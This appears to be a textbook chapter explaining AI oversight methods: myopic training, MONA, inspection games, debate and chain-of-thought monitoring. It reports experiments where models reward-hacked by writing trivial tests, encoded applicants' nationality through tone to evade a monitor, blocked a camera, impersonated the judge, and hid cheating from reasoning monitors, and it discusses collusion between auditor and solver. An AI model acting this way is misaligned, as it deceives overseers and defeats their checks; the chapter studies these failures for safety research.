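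The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, handles self-fulfilling questions. In the bank example, it queries the predictor for the chance of a run if a probability p were published. The predictor returns 0.2 + 0.7p, and the scaffold finds the value of p that equals this prediction, which is 2/3. If another question has several such values, such as 10%, 60% and 90%, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far compared with releasing nothing.

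Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, one that underestimates harm often enough to let a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

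Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short because the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training that never responds to consequences has no signal leading it towards dangerous predictors. They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

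But a neural network's errors are rarely independent. A single learned habit, such as treating warm and supportive language as safe, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training loss barely penalises the relevant errors. Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

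Despite its name, the formal definition of consequence-invariance also permits some steering of outcomes. It requires training to treat predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of the future that leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that drifts up or down at random, where published forecasts can tilt the odds. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot steer the number towards 5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It can steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

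The theorem covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own misalignment. It excludes honest mistakes, misuse and the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, which may miss a hazard. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls. No one has yet built a predictor that meets all the requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. Their design also does not start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

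## Training that rewards only immediate results

The two-day oracle had a reason to lie today only because it also counted tomorrow's reward. Developers could avoid this by training a system on immediate results alone, which researchers call myopic training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the objective at each step is

current reward + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0.

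Suppose the help desk assistant can persuade the reviewer to skip tomorrow's checks, which lowers its reward by 0.2 today and raises it by 1 tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth −0.2 + 0.9 = +0.7. With γ = 0, it is worth −0.2, so the best policy does not try to persuade the reviewer. The same reasoning applies to any plan that lowers reward now and raises it later, including plans nobody has thought of, so it seems to reduce the need to list every bad incentive.

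However, this argument covers only the best policy for the objective. During training, developers usually also tune settings, compare versions and discard the weaker ones, and any of these steps can favour a policy for its long-run effects.

### A short-sighted agent in a longer process

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour it encourages at above-chance rates, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a news recommender would predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. A myopic algorithm may hide that incentive, but a small change to the training could reveal it.

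Their test for hidden incentives is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more in the current round but reduces its reward by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Unusually for a prisoner's dilemma, the agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperating means giving up reward now to get more later.

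A simple agent trained with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. The experimenters then added population-based training, an outer loop that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards did not change, and each agent's own training still counted only immediate rewards. Yet with large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate.

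The outer loop ranks agents by their latest reward, and an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before. Krueger and colleagues imagine five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. The copy also earns 0.5 in its first round, because the agent it replaced had cooperated. After that, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing the defectors.

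Further experiments separated two causes. One is that the outer loop can optimise over a longer period than the agent does. When a different outer loop maximised total reward over a set number of rounds, agents cooperated only if that number was more than one.

The other cause is the correlation between an agent's current and previous moves, which can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning agents that estimated the value of each move by averaging the rewards it had earned. Because such an agent mostly repeats itself, its rewards for cooperating are mostly 0 and its rewards for defecting are mostly −0.5. With γ = 0, 10 of 30 agents ended up cooperating most of the time, but only after the experimenters contrived the start by giving each agent an artificial memory of defecting and fixing its initial state. Without that, the agents always learned to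 defect.

The proposed fix, context swapping, moves every agent to a different copy of the environment after each round, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although agents still cooperated on up to 20% of moves in one setting with only ten agents.

Context swapping did not work in the simulated recommender later used to test path-specific objectives. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but also increased the drift in users' interests, and rotating the recommenders among copies of the user population did not significantly reduce that drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

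A company can create an outer loop without any special algorithm by trying several myopic recommenders and keeping the most accurate one, as in the earlier trial of two oracles.

### Learning from someone who consults the model

A similar problem arises in theory with iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to answer alone. A person answers questions with help from the current model, and developers train the next model to reproduce her answers. If X is the model's answer and A(X) is the answer she gives after consulting the model, the aim is a model for which X = A(X).

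The model could close the gap between X and A(X) by changing its own answer or by influencing hers. Suppose it suggests that a repair will take x days. After reading this, she gives an estimate that averages 5 + 0.5x, and longer suggestions make her estimates vary more, with a variance of x. The expected squared difference between the two answers is

(x − 5 − 0.5x)² + x.

The first term is the error in predicting her average answer, and the second is the variation in her answers. If the model suggests 10, she also says 10 on average, so the loss is 0 + 10 = 10. If it suggests 8, she says 9 on average, so the loss is 1 + 8 = 9. A process that searches directly for the lowest loss therefore selects 8. The prediction is wrong, but the lower suggestion reduces the loss by making her easier to predict, which is a mild form of manipulation.

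Iterated amplification instead collects her answers first and treats them as fixed targets while it adjusts the model. The updates pass through the first X in X = A(X), the answer the model is learning to give, but not through the second X, the advice she has already read. If the first model suggests 0, she says 5 on average, so the next model learns to suggest 5. The one after that suggests 7.5, and the suggestions approach 10. No update rewards the model for making her answers less varied.

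Repeating the process may bring the incentive back, because each model's advice affects the targets for the next. In this example, repetition alone still leads to 10. But if developers run the whole process several times and keep the model with the lowest loss, they will prefer one that suggests 8. Their selection passes through the second X even though no individual update does. Without such selection, the incentive to manipulate is probably weaker, but it is hard to say by how much, because training towards a moving target differs from searching for a point where the answers agree.

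Even updates through only the first X reward the model for predicting the person, and much of what helps it predict her would also help it manipulate her. How much it learns about people depends on the task. Designing transistors requires little of this knowledge, but marketing them requires a lot.

### Foresight from an overseer

A system trained only on immediate results may be useless for any task that needs preparation. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In their design, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present in *MONA*, the agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

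r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Suppose an agent covers a sensor in the first step and collects a false reward of 10 in the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later reward, so the agent learns to cover the sensor. Under MONA, the agent receives only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval for the first step. If the overseer sees no benefit in covering the sensor, the agent gains nothing by doing it, even if she doesn't recognise it as sabotage.

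Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion for causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. In the agent's diagram, no path runs from its current action through those states or rewards to its utility. A path does run through the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

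### Three experiments

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The experimenters told Gemini to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested an already sorted list and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It received a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent received less reward, but it sorted the list and did better on the separate tests. Both results held across ten training runs.

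MONA removed the extra reward for writing trivial tests but gave the agent no reason to write better ones, because the reward for test-writing didn't penalise trivial tests. Suppose good and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the agent's code passes 60% of the good ones and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the fraction of tests passed, so good tests earn 0.7 in total and trivial tests earn 1.1. Under MONA, both earn 0.1, so the agent's choice may depend on its earlier habits.

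The second experiment simulated loan decisions. The model summarised an application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. The experimenters constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Correct decisions earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

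The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It described the finances of English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the experimenters switched only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the switch made no difference.

Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty. The agent then earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only through its tone.

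The third experiment used a four-by-four grid in which an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team released:

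| Training | Blocks the camera to score twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered that it could block the camera. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

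### Where the approval comes from

The overseer must judge how useful an action seems without checking what it leads to. Otherwise, her approval depends on the action's consequences, and training rewards the agent for them again. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this influenced the frozen model's decisions.

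Better forecasters can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how much reward each summary will lead to. The traders may notice the hidden signal of nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary and rewards a hack she has not noticed.

Many existing methods for rewarding individual steps break MONA's rule. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), earlier work on AI agents typically scored a step by repeatedly running the task forward from it and seeing how well the task turned out. Designers who base approval on outcomes in this way risk multi-step hacks. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, warns that step rewards not grounded in outcomes tend to favour steps that look plausible over steps that are correct.

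A commenter on *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, raised the second risk, asking whether agents would learn to impress their judges without getting anything done. One reply was that occasional misjudgments should make an agent inefficient but not useless. For example, if the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, she can approve going back at the next step. Another suggestion in the reply was to show her the immediate result of each action. The reply addresses honest mistakes by weak agents more than deliberate persuasion by capable ones.

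### The cost in performance

If the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would collect, MONA also finds the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues use this theorem to show that the method can perform well. But when the reward is flawed, the policy that collects the most reward may be one that exploits the flaw. In the camera experiment, approval calculated this way would have favoured blocking the camera. The experimenters avoided this by basing the approval on a policy optimised for the intended task. Designers of a real system may not have such a policy.

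*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition. Training on step rewards preserves the best final outcome only if the total of those rewards ranks actions compatibly with that outcome. A reversed ranking leads to worse results, and a tie can too. An overseer who doesn't understand why an action is useful can easily get the ranking wrong. For example, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. They did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

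### Hacks that remain

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. A chatbot can still earn approval by flattering a user, and in the coding experiment some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long programs kept this from being the best strategy. Designers can make the steps shorter, so that each is easier to judge and can do less damage. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may need to be very short for a very capable agent, and that nobody knows how short.

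Multi-step hacks also remain possible. Each step might happen to look good to the overseer, or an agent might have acquired a goal of its own that leads it to set up a hack. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that such an agent could choose a single action that commits its future selves to its goal, even though the training gives it no incentive to do so.

Heath began testing a more practical case, in which the overseer is a trained model that makes mistakes. In the camera grid, he replaced the exact approval with two programs that learned to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best version never produced the hack, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the result to too little training, so the agent may have failed to hack only because it had not yet learned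 to do much.

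## Contests in which honesty is meant to win

MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step, but a capable system may take steps that no person can judge. Developers could reward a second AI system for exposing errors in the first system's work. The case for this is usually an equilibrium argument like Hudson's proof about competing predictors, meant to show that the systems are honest in every equilibrium.

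### A solver and an auditor

At the help desk, the company decided how many tickets the reviewer read. Suppose an AI auditor now makes that choice, and the system it audits, the solver, can cheat or work honestly. Cheating earns the solver 1 if the auditor does not check and costs it 4 if the auditor does. A check costs the auditor 1, and catching the solver earns it 5. Economists call this an inspection game. In the table, the solver's payoff comes first:

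| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver cheats | −4, +4 | +1, 0 |
| Solver is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the auditor never checks, the solver always cheats, so the auditor gains by checking. But once the auditor always checks, the solver stops cheating and the checks are wasted. In equilibrium, both players must therefore randomize.

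If the auditor checks with probability a, cheating is worth (1 − a) − 4a = 1 − 5a to the solver. If the solver cheats with probability c, checking is worth 5c − 1 to the auditor. Each player is willing to vary its choice only if its options are worth the same, so 1 − 5a = 0 and 5c − 1 = 0. The auditor therefore checks 20% of the time, and the solver cheats 20% of the time.

If the solver's penalty rises from 4 to 9, cheating is worth 1 − 10a, so the auditor checks only 10% of the time. The solver still cheats 20% of the time, because its penalty does not affect the auditor's payoff. The share of answers with undetected cheating rises from 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, a result researchers call the paradox of penalties.

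To reduce cheating, developers have to change the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give the general formula for a game of this kind:

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

In the example, this is (5 − 1) / (5 + 0) = 80%. Doubling the reward for a catch from 5 to 10 raises it to 90%. Fining the auditor 3 for each check that finds nothing, perhaps to discourage false alarms, lowers it to 50%.

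Harsher penalties do deter cheating if the auditor can't respond by checking less. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge makes no mistakes and reviews 10% of unflagged answers, any penalty above 9 makes cheating unprofitable, even if the auditor never flags anything.

People do not play these games exactly as the theory predicts. According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments confirm that harsher punishment reduces inspection, but also show that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Trained models may also depart from the equilibrium.

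### Changing the rewards during training

Models that learn by trial and error may never settle at the equilibrium. If the solver starts to cheat slightly more than 20% of the time, the auditor learns to check more. The solver then learns to cheat less, so the auditor learns to check less, and this cycle can keep repeating. Developers would most like an honest solver and no effort spent on checks, but that outcome is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains from unchecked cheating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tried to hold the models near that outcome by changing the rewards during training.

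In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, acted as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or abstained. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose the next set of rewards from eight candidates, favouring sets that had led to good results. A correct program that the auditor left alone counted as 1, a caught error as 0.5, an abstention as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and an uncaught error as −1.

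Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong program a hallucination. On 200 held-out problems, hallucinations fell from 61.9% of the solver's responses to 28.6%. They stayed near 60% when the rewards were fixed or the solver trained without an auditor. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% for a pair trained on fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

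One of the fixed sets of rewards led to the failure that the inspection game predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor earned less reward for checking, and by the 46th round it was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Most of the solver's remaining errors then went unnoticed.

The cut in hallucinations is less impressive than it sounds, because the solver also learned to abstain much more often. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the pair with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. It did tend to decline problems it would have failed. When the experimenters forced it to answer everything, it failed 99% of the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, compared with 85% of the full set. But a low hallucination rate proves little by itself, since a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining reached 1% by abstaining on 97.5% of the held-out problems.

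Each result comes from a single training run. By the end, the controller rated all eight sets of rewards almost equally, between 0.260 and 0.278, so varying the rewards may have mattered more than finding the right ones. The rewards also relied on running each program against reliable tests, which do not exist for many of the tasks that developers most want to oversee.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest for questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies loses to an honest opponent, and in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

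The judge only has to check one step of the argument. Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of 1,024 steps gives a certain result. Bob asks her for the result halfway through and says which half contains a mistake. They then split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake in each round, so an honest Bob can always narrow the dispute to a step that is wrong.

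That requires Bob to know which half is wrong. The original analysis assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could always work it out. Real systems can't always do so, which means the proof doesn't carry over to them.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as the debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no fix for it.

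A standard example uses a number N that is the product of two very large primes. Computers can quickly establish that N is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice divides it again, and he almost certainly ends up disputing a true claim.

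Bob loses even though he knows he is right. The judge can't side with him whenever he says an argument must be flawed somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. So Alice can win by lying, and honesty is no longer her best strategy.

### Betting on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high, and the debate continues about that subclaim. Apart from a factor that grows each round, she earns

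direction × (outcome − Bob's probability),

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". She can also accept his estimate, for a direction of 0. In the last round, human judgment supplies the outcome. In earlier rounds, the outcome comes from the new probabilities Bob gives when Alice splits the subclaim further, so she profits if his estimates contradict one another. Bob loses whatever she earns.

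Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, says "too low" and the judge then settles it, she expects

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Saying "too high" is also worth 0. Alice cannot profit from a flaw that is hidden from her too.

The main theorem generalizes this, using the depth of the debate, d, and a number ρ that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and uses an argument with sensitivity at most ρ, she expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Bob lies, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge, and the growing factor makes Alice's earnings at that point larger than her earlier losses.

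The theorem also protects the judge from a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

Pr(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes, but the computation he needs grows with 1/η². It also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice must split her claims into only a few parts at a time. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004, and one who is always wrong earns at most η. Training has to detect that small difference despite the noise in individual debates.

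### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument has sensitivity ρ if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, a 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

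If Alice's argument is too sensitive to small changes in its probabilities, Bob can reject a true claim by lowering every probability slightly. Each estimate is then so close to the truth that Alice gains little by disputing it. True answers therefore need stable arguments to win, but false answers lose on average even without stability. The protocol is cautious and rejects even correct arguments if they depend on many exact steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

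An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found the error, repaired the proof and are now co-authors. The old definition used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits the chance of error in each subclaim separately.

The corrected theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its proof constructs his strategy by a procedure that requires knowing the correct answers. Nobody can run that procedure, so training has to find him some other way. Under a second theorem, Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε if she commits to the best strategy given that Bob will respond to it as well as he can. For ε = 1%, that means more than 95%, but with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem requires suitable arguments to exist for all but about one question in 25,600.

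### What else a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before relying on such a result. They consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false findings. Their argument rests on four claims:

- The system has become good at the debate game.
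- Being good at the game means being mostly honest.
- The system will not become much less honest while in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theorems about debate support the claim that honesty wins at equilibrium, but not the claim that training reaches that equilibrium. Reaching it depends on exploration, because training can reinforce a winning strategy only if the system tries it. A debater that never attempts an honest rebuttal, by chance or on purpose, may settle on a strategy that looks stable but is far from the equilibrium. Developers would therefore need evidence that the system explores enough during training.

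The third claim matters because the system will face new questions after release, and its honesty in training may not carry over to them. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debate training while the system is in use. The fourth is necessary because a mostly honest system can still choose when to lie. If it answers 10,000 questions and lies in 1% of cases, it tells 100 lies, and those could be on the questions where they do the most damage. The sketch would therefore not cover uses in which a single false answer could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues consider the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

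### What happens when models train by debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model's judgments supply the reward for another. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

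In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution and decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, Bob first wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The same model played both Alice and Bob. Neither version used the correct answers in training, so the experimenters could use them to see when Alice was fooling the judge.

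| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which matters more than the gain of two percentage points. In the baseline, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. Without correct answers to check against, developers would not know when to stop training, so a method that holds its peak is much more useful than one that briefly reaches it.

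Bob was less honest than debate is supposed to make him. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on defeating them, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his critiques identified steps Alice had skipped, and others quibbled about the problem's wording. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

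To see how much debate depends on a capable judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The baseline failed faster. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it raised accuracy further, almost to that of the normal judge given only the critique. But the debates got worse. Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and she responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own.

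In another test, the experimenters told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak as before, with or without debate. With the weakened judge, they also told Bob to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict. Alice still learned to solve the problems about as well, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to mislead may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

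The results leave the original claim about lies in doubt. When the experimenters trained Bob separately on the correct answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the difference. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in subjective questions.

They also looked for signs that training had reached an equilibrium by matching each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. A steady win rate wouldn't have been enough evidence, since both players may be changing at the same pace. Both players improved at first, then levelled off about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycles. This suggests that training had settled, but the test included only opponents from the same run, so a differently trained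 Bob might still beat this Alice. The game also had only one critique and no probabilities, so the theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't apply to it.

### When the players cooperate

At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may gain by changing together. In the inspection game, both players earn an average of 0 at equilibrium. Suppose the solver always cheats and the auditor checks only 10% of the time. The solver then earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per answer, and the auditor earns 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Both do better, and every answer is dishonest. The auditor could earn more in the short run by checking every time, but the solver would then stop cheating. Over many rounds, both therefore have a reason to keep the arrangement.

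Zero-sum rewards remove this incentive because Bob loses any vote that Alice gains, but they don't address goals outside the game. If both debaters had the goal of getting a false result past the judge, Bob could lose on purpose. Using one model for both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did, makes a shared goal more likely.

The run in which both players were instructed to mislead comes closest to testing this. Alice was supposed to give wrong answers, and Bob was supposed to defend them, which would have lost him votes. Training on the score ended the arrangement because Alice went back to solving the problems. But these goals came from a prompt and had to compete with the reward throughout training. Two models that understood the situation might cooperate only on the few questions where it mattered to them, and lose too little reward for training to correct the behavior.

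Random reviews of unflagged answers make such cooperation riskier. Developers can also test an auditor by planting errors for it to find. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a human monitor honest. The planted errors would have to look like real ones, or an AI auditor could report only the planted ones.

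## Penalising misconduct that a monitor notices

In a contest between a solver and an auditor, both players learn. A simpler method uses a fixed monitor to flag bad behaviour, and training penalises whatever it flags. The reviewer at the help desk worked this way, and her penalties made it worthwhile to disguise errors. The method is more complicated with language models because a monitor can check a model's reasoning as well as its actions.

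### Penalising bad intentions

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text often reveals that a model is cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the chain of thought also affects the reward. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that surveys the debate, they trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor searched its reasoning for reward hacks, such as making tests pass without writing a working program.

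Baum, Binkytė and colleagues report in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) that light training against the monitor improved the model's behaviour, but that under heavier training the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer showed it.

One penalty can have both effects. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.3 on average, while cheating earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 90% of cheating if the model writes out its plan and 20% if it doesn't.

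| Behaviour | Reward without the monitor | Reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, plan written out | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cheating, plan left out | 1 | 0.8 |

Without the monitor, the model has no reason to leave its plan out of its reasoning. The monitor makes open cheating earn less than honesty, so a model that has only cheated openly becomes more honest. But if training continues until the model happens to cheat without mentioning its plan, that cheating earns 0.8, and training reinforces it instead. For honesty to earn the most, the monitor would have to catch more than 70% of the cheating that the reasoning does not reveal.

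### Graders that never see the reasoning

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought at all. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that rewarding well-behaved reasoning could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. People can still monitor the reasoning, as long as what they find does not affect the reward.

The argument for this rule is short. If the reward r depends only on the output y, the expected score of a policy π is

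V(π) = Σ_y P(y | π) × r(y).

The reasoning does not appear in this formula. Two policies that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities get the same score, however openly they reason, so a model gains nothing by disguising its reasoning.

The model also gains nothing by being open. As with utility indifference, the argument shows only that neither option is favoured, so something else has to break the tie. The difficulty of the task can do this. If a model needs to write out a plan to complete the task, omitting the plan leads to worse outputs and a lower reward. That would fit a finding in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. On easier tasks, a model can do without the written plan.

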